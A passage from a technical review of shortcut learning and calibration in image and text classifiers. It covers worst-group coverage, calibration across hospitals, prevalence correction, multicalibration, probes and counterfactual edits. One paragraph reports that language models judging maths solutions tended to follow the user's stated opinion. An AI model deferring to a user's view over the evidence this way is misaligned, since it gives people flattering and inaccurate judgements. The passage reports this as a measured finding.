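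As a remedy, they used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abstention improved the worst group's accuracy on models trained this way, but group DRO requires group labels during training. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still lists the risk and recommends auditing confidence scores for spurious correlations.

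Another proposed remedy is a fairness criterion called sufficiency. With $S$ for the score and $A$ for an attribute such as gender, it requires

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S),$$

so that a given score means the same for everyone. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that any score calibrated within each group satisfies this, and that any score satisfying it can be made calibrated within each group by relabelling its values. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, proved that under this criterion abstention improves performance in every group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict numbers. For classifiers the reason is simple. If confidence is calibrated among men, the answers given about men at 0.9 or above are right at least 90% of the time.

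That guarantee covers men as a group, but not blond men in particular. Suppose 2% of the men in a dataset are blond, and a classifier gives every man a 0.02 probability of blond hair. The classifier is perfectly calibrated among men, but it is 98% confident and wrong about every blond man, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 removes none of these errors. Calibration among blond men alone is not a sensible goal either, because they all have the same label and any probability of blond hair below 1 would be too low.

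### Coverage of the worst group

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a probability. The method first scores how badly each label fits an image, for example as 1 minus its predicted probability. It then uses held-out images with known labels to find the threshold that 90% of the true labels' scores fall below. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of inputs answered.

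*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* uses "calibration" to mean choosing this threshold, not matching confidence to accuracy. With one threshold for all Waterbirds images, an ordinary classifier built on CLIP features produced sets of labels that included the right one for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

The shared threshold can reach its overall target while failing a small group. If the worst group makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data used to set the threshold, its shortfall from the target is exactly

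$$\text{target} - \text{cov}_{\text{worst}} = (1-\pi)\,(\text{cov}_{\text{others}} - \text{cov}_{\text{worst}}).$$

Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of that data. With 51% coverage for them, the other groups need only 91% coverage to bring the overall figure to the 90% target.

The remedy is a separate threshold for each combination of label and background. For a bird photographed on land, the method tests "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" against the threshold for landbirds on land. This requires knowing the background but not the true label. The separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst group from 51% to 85% without changing the classifier.

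The training method mattered much less when groups had separate thresholds. Worst-group coverage differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate ones. Retraining an entire image network with three different objectives gave a similar result, with a difference of 25 points under a shared threshold and 0.4 under separate ones. For two of the three scoring rules, coverage using backgrounds predicted by a second classifier stayed within 2 points of coverage using the true backgrounds in 30 of 34 cases.

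Separate thresholds are designed to reach the target in each group, so the high coverage is expected. With all four image networks tested, they made the average set smaller on CelebA but larger on Waterbirds. For the classifier built on CLIP features, the average set for waterbirds on land grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since there are only two classes, at least 28% of those sets contained both labels and gave no information. The paper cites a 2025 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions with the help of prediction sets, and equal coverage produced the largest disparity in outcomes of any rule tested.

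Separate thresholds maintain their coverage when the shortcut becomes less reliable. Lowering the share of test images whose background matched the bird from 95% to 50% changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points. All images in a group share the same label and background, so this shift changes the sizes of the groups but not the kind of images in them. A calibrated probability may not stay calibrated under this shift, because it depends on how often waterbirds appear on land.

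### Calibration in every environment

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use calibration to look for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of those patients at one hospital are ill and 95% at another, this suggests that the score depends on something that varies between hospitals.

An environment $E$ is a source of data, such as a hospital. Wald and colleagues define a representation $\Phi(X)$ of the input as containing a spurious correlation if the label still depends on the environment once $\Phi(X)$ is known. They treat the classifier's output $f(X)$ as such a representation, and call a classifier invariant if, for every score $\alpha$ and every pair of training environments $e$ and $e'$,

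$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha, E = e) = P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha, E = e').$$

By their lemma, a classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant, since both sides of the equation then equal $\alpha$. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated in all of these environments by relabelling its scores in the same way everywhere, without raising its squared error in any of them. For example, if in every hospital 80% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 calibrates that score in all of them.

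Calibration in the training hospitals does not by itself guarantee calibration in a new one. Wald and colleagues proved when it does for a simple kind of data. The label is 1 with probability $\eta$ in every environment, and the features are Gaussian given the label. Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the means and variances of $d_{\text{sp}}$ spurious features change with the environment. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than $2d_{\text{sp}}$ environments that are not specially arranged, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is therefore calibrated in every other environment of this kind.

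The case of one spurious feature shows why. Write $s$ for the weighted sum of features on which the classifier bases its score. In environment $i$, let $m_i$ be the distance between the average values of $s$ in the two classes, and $v_i$ its variance within a class. The true log odds are then

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{m_i}{v_i}\,s + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A classifier calibrated everywhere needs the same ratio $m_i/v_i = t$ in every environment. Suppose the spurious feature has weight $w$, a distance between class averages of $\mu_i$, and variance $\sigma_i^2$. With $a$ and $b$ for the contributions of the stable features, the condition becomes

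$$a + w\mu_i = t\,(b + w^2\sigma_i^2).$$

If $w$ is not zero, the points $(\sigma_i^2, \mu_i)$ must all lie on one line. Any two points lie on a line, so two hospitals may not be enough to reveal the shortcut. Three points rarely do, so with three hospitals the weight $w$ must be zero except by coincidence.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding:

- There are no hidden variables, and the environment does not affect the label directly. In the Gaussian example, the disease must be equally common in every hospital. If it isn't, even a classifier that uses only the lung becomes miscalibrated. In a second theorem, about predicting numbers, the outcome's frequency may vary through its causes, such as smoking.
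- The classifier is linear, and each environment supplies unlimited data.
- The number of environments grows with the number of spurious features. Fifty such features would require at least 101 hospitals.

Wald and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification. They also note that a constant score equal to the base rate is calibrated in every environment of this kind, so calibration has to be combined with accuracy.

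A later result makes the idea harder to apply to large networks. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that even in very simple settings, a classifier that fits its training data perfectly cannot satisfy such invariance properties. A calibration penalty computed on the training examples also has little left to correct once the network classifies all of them correctly with nearly full confidence.

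### Tests of multi-environment calibration

Wald and colleagues tried three ways to improve calibration across environments. The simplest is to choose, among sufficiently accurate models, the one with the lowest average ECE over the training environments. A second method, robust calibration, relabels the scores of a finished model with a single non-decreasing function, chosen to minimise the error in the environment where it is largest. The third, CLOvE, adds a penalty during training. For $m$ examples from one environment, the penalty is

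$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the confidence, $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is larger for similar confidences. Errors in the same direction at similar confidence add up, while errors in opposite directions cancel. CLOvE sums the penalty over environments. Since it uses the confidence of the chosen answer, it can miss cases where overconfident "ill" answers cancel underconfident "healthy" ones.

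Researchers trained 300 models on Colored MNIST and compared each model's average expected calibration error (ECE) across the training environments with its accuracy after the link between colour and digit was reversed. The correlation was −0.92. The penalty used in invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that work equally well in all environments, had a correlation of only −0.59 with that accuracy. Low ECE across environments was therefore a good sign of robustness in this task, where the environments differed in the same correlation that was later reversed.

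The table shows the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way on two realistic tasks. Camelyon17 requires detecting tumours in tissue images from an unseen hospital. In CivilComments, the environments are demographic groups. "Pooled relabelling" fits one non-decreasing function to the scores from all environments together.

| Dataset | No change | Pooled relabelling | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
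|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE performed best, but much of its gain did not come from removing shortcuts. Pooled relabelling alone produced half of the gain on Camelyon17 and about 80% of it on CivilComments. This relabelling is non-decreasing, so in a two-class task it can only move the score at which the answer switches class, and it doesn't change which features the model uses. The Camelyon17 results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points across four runs of the unchanged model.

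Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, compared CLOvE with other methods on regression tasks. When they chose settings using only training environments, CLOvE reduced the error in predicting incomes for new occupations from 0.487 to 0.455. When estimating wealth from satellite images of new countries, its predictions correlated slightly less with the true values than those from ordinary training (0.46 versus 0.48). CLOvE did better on this task only when they tuned it on data from the new countries, which a real user would not have.

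### Calibration to each group's disease rate

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Wald and colleagues. They treat calibration within shortcut groups as the source of the problem. A shortcut group is all the examples with the same value of the shortcut, such as all patients with a drain. Ordinary training calibrates the classifier's scores in each group to that group's disease rate in the training data. If 75% of training patients with drains and 25% of those without are ill, the classifier builds those rates into its scores.

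Their remedy is to calibrate every group to the same rate $\pi^*$. If $\pi_g$ is the training disease rate in group $g$, the correction turns a calibrated score $r$ into a new score $r'$ with the odds

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \cdot \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}.$$

For $\pi^* = 0.5$, this divides the odds by $\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)$, so it divides them by 3 for patients with drains and multiplies them by 3 for patients without. Applied to the earlier Bayes example, it removes the drain's effect completely:

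| Drain | Lung | Original score | Share ill, training hospital | Share ill, second hospital | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Suspicious | 0.86 | 86% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Yes | Clear | 0.60 | 60% | 33% | 0.33 |
| No | Suspicious | 0.40 | 40% | 67% | 0.67 |
| No | Clear | 0.14 | 14% | 33% | 0.33 |

In practice, the original scores are rarely calibrated. Kina and Petersen therefore fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation data, weighting ill and healthy patients so that they count equally. They also propose a training penalty that compares the average scores of patients with and without drains, separately among the ill and the healthy.

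To build their main dataset, Kina and Petersen ran their drain detector on all frontal X-rays in CheXpert. They kept only images with scores in roughly the highest or lowest tenth and used one image per patient. This gave 2,307 training images, 577 validation images and 100 test images. Three quarters of the training and validation cases were aligned, while the test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease.

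The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs, before and after the correction. DenseNet is the fully trained network. MedSigLIP, like MedImageInsight, is a large pretrained model whose weights stayed unchanged.

| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Conflicting, before | Conflicting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
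| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The correction raised DenseNet's AUROC on conflicting cases from well below chance to 0.73 without retraining. It barely changes the order of patients within each drain group, but it shifts the two groups' scores relative to each other. This shift affects the conflicting AUROC, which compares ill patients without drains to healthy patients with them. DenseNet's scores therefore already contained information about the lung, but the drain outweighed it. Temperature scaling can't produce this improvement because it applies the same change to every patient's score.

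The correction lowers performance on aligned cases because a drain no longer helps to identify the ill patients who have one. This drop suggests that much of the original 0.995 came from the drain. The comparison does not include a network trained on data without the shortcut, so it does not show how much DenseNet failed to learn about the lung.

For the pretrained models, by contrast, the correction seems to have gone too far, making a drain lower the score. These models did much better on conflicting cases than on aligned ones, but they should do about equally well on both if their corrected scores ignored drains. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which Kina and Petersen use to summarise performance, rose for both models, but it does not show which way the remaining error goes.

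With 100 test images, the conflicting cases include only about 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The improvement from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between methods are not reliable.

The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The drain detector reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 labelled images, and the researchers avoided most of the detector's mistakes by discarding about four fifths of the X-rays. A hospital has to classify every patient, so it would need a better detector or a person to record the drains.

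### Groups are not environments

Wald and colleagues call for calibration in every environment, while Kina and Petersen see calibration in every shortcut group as a cause of problems. The two claims are compatible because the shortcut has the same value throughout a shortcut group, while a change of environment changes how that value relates to the label. For example, all patients in the drain group have a drain, but how likely they are to be ill changes from one hospital to another.

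In the training hospital, the original score in the Bayes example is perfectly calibrated both for patients with drains and for patients without them. It is miscalibrated in the second hospital, where it gives a probability of 0.86 to patients of whom 67% are ill. The new score is calibrated overall in each hospital, because 67% of patients with suspicious lungs are ill in both. But it is miscalibrated within the training hospital's drain groups, where it gives 0.67 to patients with a drain and a suspicious lung, 86% of whom are ill. Calibration within subgroups can therefore require miscalibration across hospitals, and vice versa.

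Multicalibration puts this in exact terms. It requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once. With a function $h(X)$ that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)] = 0$$

for every group in a chosen collection. Wu and colleagues point out that the best possible predictor on the training data, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, always satisfies this if the groups depend only on the input. A drain is visible in the input, so no check within drain groups can fault a predictor that makes the best use of drains.

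Wu and colleagues extend the condition to weights $h(X, Y)$ that also depend on the label. To represent environment $e$, they use

$$h_e(x, y) = \frac{p_e(x, y)}{p(x, y)},$$

the probability of an example in that environment divided by its probability in the pooled data. Weighting the pooled data this way reproduces the environment. Suppose the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients. Ill patients with drains make up 37.5% of the first hospital's patients and 25% of the second's, so they make up 31.25% of the pool. Healthy patients with drains make up 12.5%, 25% and 18.75%. To reproduce the second hospital, ill patients with drains need a weight of 0.8 and healthy ones a weight of 1.33. If the lungs look alike, the two kinds of patient may be indistinguishable in an X-ray, so no weight based on the image alone could do this.

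A drain detector trained on the pooled data gives every patient with a drain a probability of 62.5%, which is calibrated for the pooled group of patients with drains. But the true rate is 75% in the first hospital and 50% in the second, so checking calibration by hospital shows that the detector is miscalibrated in each. Wu and colleagues proved that multicalibration with these weights is equivalent to invariance across the environments, and that an approximate version of either implies an approximate version of the other.

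A classifier can be calibrated in every training hospital and still rely on a shortcut if the image reveals where it was taken. A flexible network could rely on drains when it detects the first hospital's scanner and ignore them otherwise. It would be calibrated in both hospitals, because the image alone would determine how much weight drains receive. Its scores would be wrong in a third hospital that has the same scanner as the first but different practices for placing drains. The theorem of Wald and colleagues avoids this case because a linear classifier cannot change the weight it gives a drain from one image to another.

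Wu and colleagues developed MC-Pseudolabel to achieve the extended form of multicalibration. It groups examples by their current prediction, fits the outcomes in each group using the environment weights, and retrains the model on the fitted values, repeating these steps until the fit stops improving. On the income task, it reduced the error from 0.487 with ordinary training to 0.428. A model trained on data from the new occupations reached 0.332, so MC-Pseudolabel closed a little over a third of the gap. On the satellite images, its advantage over ordinary training (0.50 against 0.48) was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Wu and colleagues proved that the procedure converges for Gaussian data, and tested it only on predicting numbers.

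All these methods need environments in which the shortcut's reliability differs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this assumption for IRM and creates its training environments by varying the strength of the shortcut. This is harder with natural data. If every hospital places drains the same way, a drain detector can be calibrated in all of them. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) calls the problem a paradox, because choosing good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious, and identifying those correlations requires good environments. It proposes learning the environments from the data.

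### Adapting to a new hospital

Removing the drain's influence is not always the best goal. If drains are informative in a new hospital, a score that ignores them wastes evidence. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, therefore replace the old relationship between shortcut and disease with the new one. Their classifier predicts the label $y$ and the shortcut $z$ together. For a new hospital, they compute

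$$p_{\text{new}}(y, z \mid x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y, z \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y, z)}\; p_{\text{new}}(y, z).$$

The division removes the old frequencies, and the multiplication puts in the new ones. In a hospital where a drain raises the odds of disease to 9 to 1, a patient with a drain and a suspicious lung would get odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. In a hospital where drains are unrelated to disease, the same patient would get a probability of 0.67.

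Sun and colleagues estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled images. They start with the old frequencies, compute the probabilities for a batch of images, average those probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat. This works only if the original probabilities are calibrated, so they first apply a version of temperature scaling with an extra adjustment for each combination of label and shortcut.

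The tests used CheXpert and Colored MNIST and varied the correlation between label and shortcut. The ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Methods that ignore the shortcut performed equally well at every correlation. The adapted classifier outperformed them when the correlation was strong in either direction, because it could use the shortcut as evidence.

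The method assumes that images with the same label and shortcut look alike in both hospitals. A new scanner, or a different mix of mild and severe cases, would violate this assumption. The method also requires shortcut labels for the training images, though not for new patients.

In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the shortcut without shortcut labels, using the predictions of a second network trained to rely on the easiest cue. The main network's training loss adds $\ln P(y, a)$ to the logit of label $y$, where $a$ is the estimated value of the shortcut and $P(y, a)$ is how often the two occur together. This weakens the training signal for the network to learn those frequencies itself. In the Bayes example, the added term supplies the drain's 1.10 during training, so the network's own logits need only represent the lung. They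 proved that, if each image shows one value of the shortcut, the loss leads to the highest average accuracy over all combinations of label and shortcut. The loss is not designed to produce calibrated probabilities in a particular hospital.

### Evidential alignment

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also work without shortcut labels, and use "calibration" in a third sense. Their "evidential calibration" means retraining a network's last layer on weighted examples. The network first learns to output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty are

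$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1).$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty $u$ is 1. With two classes and evidence of 17 and 1, $S$ is 20, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and $u$ is 0.1. In the second stage, each example the network classified correctly gets a weight of 1, and each misclassified example gets a weight of $u$.

Ye and colleagues' formula gives misclassified examples less weight, although they describe it as giving them more, because $u$ can never exceed 1. A confident mistake with an uncertainty of 0.1 counts only a tenth as much as a correct answer, and such mistakes are most likely on conflicting examples. Either the printed formula differs from the one they used, or the improvement comes from other parts of the method, such as sampling the classes equally often.

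After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, with groups based on diagnosis, race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%. These accuracies do not establish whether the retrained networks' confidence matches how often they are right in any group.

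## Signs of shortcut reliance when concept labels are missing

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may have thousands of images but no trusted labels to check it with. Its staff can still study how the classifier's confidence behaves by comparing several trained copies, measuring how early in the network confidence rises, or editing the images. With a language model, they can also track confidence as it writes out its reasoning.

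### Disagreement within an ensemble

When several rules fit the training data, networks that start from different random weights may learn different rules and make conflicting predictions on new inputs. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested whether shortcuts cause such disagreement. As in the ensembles of concept detectors, they measured disagreement by the epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty, but they rescaled it from 0 to 1. If three networks are each certain of a different one of three classes, disagreement is 1. If two are certain of the same class and the third is certain of another, it is 0.58. If all three give every class a probability of one third, it is 0, because their predictions are identical.

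One experiment used ensembles of three networks trained to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In some training sets, the colour of the whole image indicated the class in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. In others, a single coloured pixel did. The test images were ordinary zeros, which were absent from training. When the colour was reliable enough, the networks were nearly certain about most zeros but predicted different classes, so disagreement was close to 1. Without a shortcut, uncertainty varied widely from image to image, and few zeros produced full disagreement. The published plots cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, so they may overstate how common disagreement was.

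The contradictions probably arose because the zeros had no colour cue. Training does not determine how a network that relies on colour will classify images without it. As with the ensembles of concept detectors, the disagreement disappears when all members learn the same shortcut, which Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. The disagreement was weaker from the start when the shortcut was a single pixel, and when every training image had the pixel, the networks' predictions began to agree again later in training. Ambiguous data can also cause disagreement without any shortcut.

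The networks in an ensemble can agree even when they should be uncertain. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks with different weights had learned nearly the same function. On classification tasks, their disagreement was low, rarely exceeding 0.1, and they still agreed on shifted data, where errors grew.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust the size of an ensemble's disagreement. Where the data leave some weights undetermined, training leaves them at their random starting values. Disagreement then depends on the spread of those starting values, $\alpha$, while the correct uncertainty depends on the spread of plausible values, $\tau$. The ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value, so halving the starting spread cuts the variance to a quarter with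 the same data. BEARS trains its members to disagree, but ordinary ensembles depend on chance differences between members. These include the ensemble whose uncertainty tracked errors in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### Confidence by layer

An image network processes its input in successive layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes, so a simple shortcut might raise confidence earlier than a disease would. To test this, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers of a trained network. They measured how far each probe's predicted probability of disease, $f_\ell(x)$, was from 0.5. Averaged over $n$ images, this is

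$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|f_\ell(x_i) - 0.5\bigr|,$$

which is ordinary two-class confidence minus 0.5.

Researchers added shortcuts to the CheXpert X-rays that matched the diagnosis in every training image. These included faint noise across the whole image and a small square. A network trained with the noise, or with a square in a fixed place, found every collapsed lung when the shortcut matched the diagnosis and none when it conflicted.

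As expected, the noise made the probes extremely overconfident in the earliest layers compared with probes on a network trained on clean X-rays. The squares did so mainly in later layers. The comparison with the clean network is essential because some concepts, such as hair colour, are also easy to recognise, so high confidence in an early layer does not by itself indicate a shortcut. Anyone with enough clean X-rays to train that network could also use them to test for the shortcut directly.

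Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. They attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They expected drains, like the squares, to raise confidence late, and differences between scanners, like the noise, to raise it early. The pattern did not clearly hold:

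- **Collapsed lungs and drains.** Confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks of layers, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for ill patients and stayed below 0.25 for healthy ones. Pedersen and colleagues consider this late rise consistent with reliance on drains. But it also occurred in ill patients without drains, so a network that recognises the lung itself in its later layers could produce the same curves.
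- **Enlarged hearts and scanners.** The curves for the two scanner manufacturers were similar and did not look like those of a shortcut.
- **Collapsed lungs and scanners.** Confidence rose early, as expected. But the test set had only four ill patients from one manufacturer, whose images also carry a letter "R" that could act as a localised shortcut.

The drain labels for healthy patients came from software. Of five images that the researchers inspected, three had a drain that the label missed.

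The final probes were also miscalibrated, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut. For the healthy patients in the drain comparison, predictions were on average less than 25 percentage points from 50%, so the average predicted probability of disease was above 25%. Since 90% of the test patients were healthy, the average prediction for all patients must have been above 22%, while only 10% were ill. The probe therefore overestimated how common the disease was, which can happen without any reliance on drains.

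There may be no fixed depth at which shortcuts appear. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks in parallel so that some layers learned from data with a shortcut and others from clean data. No single block of layers caused the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the concept. Their relative contributions varied widely with the dataset and the type of network, so a warning threshold chosen for one network may not work for another.

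### Edited images

Removing a drain from an X-ray without changing the lung tests whether a classifier relies on drains, even if there is no label for whether the lung has collapsed. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, made such edits with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method adds noise to the original image, then removes it while a separate classifier steers the result towards "drain" or "no drain". A mask confines the changes to a small area.

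The method was tested on classifiers trained on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table shows the average absolute change in predicted probability after an edit.

| Shortcut | Task | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Chest drain | Collapsed lung | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
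| Ruler | Malignant skin lesion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Smile | Age | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The response to the edits grew with the strength of the shortcut in all four tasks. But the edits also changed predictions when the shortcut was uninformative, so a change of 0.12 is not evidence of reliance on pacemakers.

Averaging the changes with their signs helps separate the two effects. At 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. At 50%, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so most of the 0.12 came from increases and decreases that cancelled out. For the smile classifier at 50%, removing a smile lowered the score by 0.09, but adding one also lowered it, by 0.04. Adding and removing a smile are unlikely to have the same effect, so the editing process itself probably lowered the score.

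Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature also prevents shortcuts from being missed. With drains at 100%, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A test that only removed drains would have almost missed this shortcut, which reduced the classifier's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data.

The greatest risk is that an edit changes the concept. If the generator learned from images in which drains and collapsed lungs occur together, it may also make the lung look healthy when it removes the drain, and a good classifier should then become less confident. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by using the mask and by training the steering classifier for medical images only on images of ill patients. They still found edits that changed more than the intended feature. Training the steering classifier also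 requires labels for the shortcut.

A simpler test shows the classifier only the object or only the shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background linked to the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. Their score is

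$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A negative score means that the shortcut alone is more useful to the classifier than the object alone. Ordinary networks had negative scores for the square at every strength tested. For backgrounds and colours, they relied mostly on the object when the shortcut was weak and increasingly on the shortcut as it became stronger.

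Images showing only the background or only the object could test what confidence depends on. Given only the background, a detector that depends on the object should report confidence close to the base rate. However, a piece of clothing cut out of its background looks unlike anything in the training data, so low confidence in it could reflect the unfamiliar format. The test also requires a mask showing where the object is, and no mask can separate a colour cast from the clothing it covers.

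Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction, are a poor substitute for these tests. Dembinsky and colleagues trained some networks to produce maps that focused on the object. This increased the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut was random. Training on images that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

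### Rewritten text

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to text in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. In one task, a language model had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the shortcut was gender. In another, it had to decide whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion.

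Write $\tau(x, s)$ for a text $x$ rewritten to have shortcut value $s$, and $f^*(x)$ for the best prediction from the concept evidence alone. If the concept evidence and the shortcut are independent given the label, a classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly satisfies

$$\text{logit}\, f(\tau(x, s)) = \text{logit}\, f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}.$$

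This is the sum from the Bayes example, where $\lambda$ was 1.10 with a drain and −1.10 without. Removing the drain should therefore lower the log odds by 2.20 for every patient. The average shift between two versions of the same inputs measures the shortcut's strength and requires no labels. Matton and colleagues treat a shift below 0.5 as weak.

Averaging the scores of the edited versions can also improve the prediction. In the Bayes example, a patient with a suspicious lung gets a score of 0.86 with a drain and 0.40 without. The average is 0.63, close to the 0.67 that the lung alone supports. For a clear lung, the average is 0.37, and the lung alone supports 0.33. A plain average therefore ranks patients correctly but is slightly miscalibrated. In the training data, 58% of patients with suspicious lungs have drains. Weighting the two scores by 58% and 42% gives 0.67, but finding those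 weights requires information about the training data.

In the experiments, the shortcut was 95% reliable in training and reversed at test time. On the maths task, the fine-tuned models had an AUROC of 0.06 and an ECE of 0.89, so they were almost always confident and wrong. Averaging over the rewritten versions raised the AUROC to 0.70 and lowered the ECE to 0.15. The problem also occurred without the artificial training data. Models without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.11 on the same test because they tended to follow the user's opinion.

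The calculation assumes that the rewriting changes only the shortcut. This is easy to ensure when inserting a sentence, but harder when rewriting a whole text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that a language model asked to change the sentiment of a text may also correct typos or change its length and tone. They studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models, but the same problem applies to classifiers.

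Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose correcting typos raises a score by 0.5 and a positive tone raises it by 0.2. Rewriting a negative review with typos as a positive one without typos then raises its score by 0.7, which overstates the effect of tone. Rewriting that version to be negative again leaves the typos corrected, so the two rewritten versions differ by 0.2, the correct effect. This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and their effect simply adds to the effect of tone. If the rewriter lengthens texts only when it makes them positive, the errors do not cancel.

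Physics problems allow stricter control. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 sets of four problems that differ only in one irrelevant detail or in the units of a quantity, and used algebra software to prove that the answer stays the same. One set asks for an object's kinetic energy and varies the laboratory's floor area from 10 to 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, answered every version correctly, but the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8. On half of the 140 sets tested, some version of the problem lowered this probability by a factor of at least 1.65. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a drop that large on 22.9% of sets.

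These figures may overstate the problem. Mishra and colleagues used the largest drop among three comparisons, so random variation can push a set over the threshold. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, such as 6.9 next to 6.928, but a model that rounded its answer to 6.9 would also give the exact answer a much lower probability. An irrelevant detail is also not necessarily a shortcut feature, and there is no evidence that floor area predicted answers in the training data. The experiment does show that a model's confidence can be unstable even when its answer is correct.

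### Confidence during written reasoning

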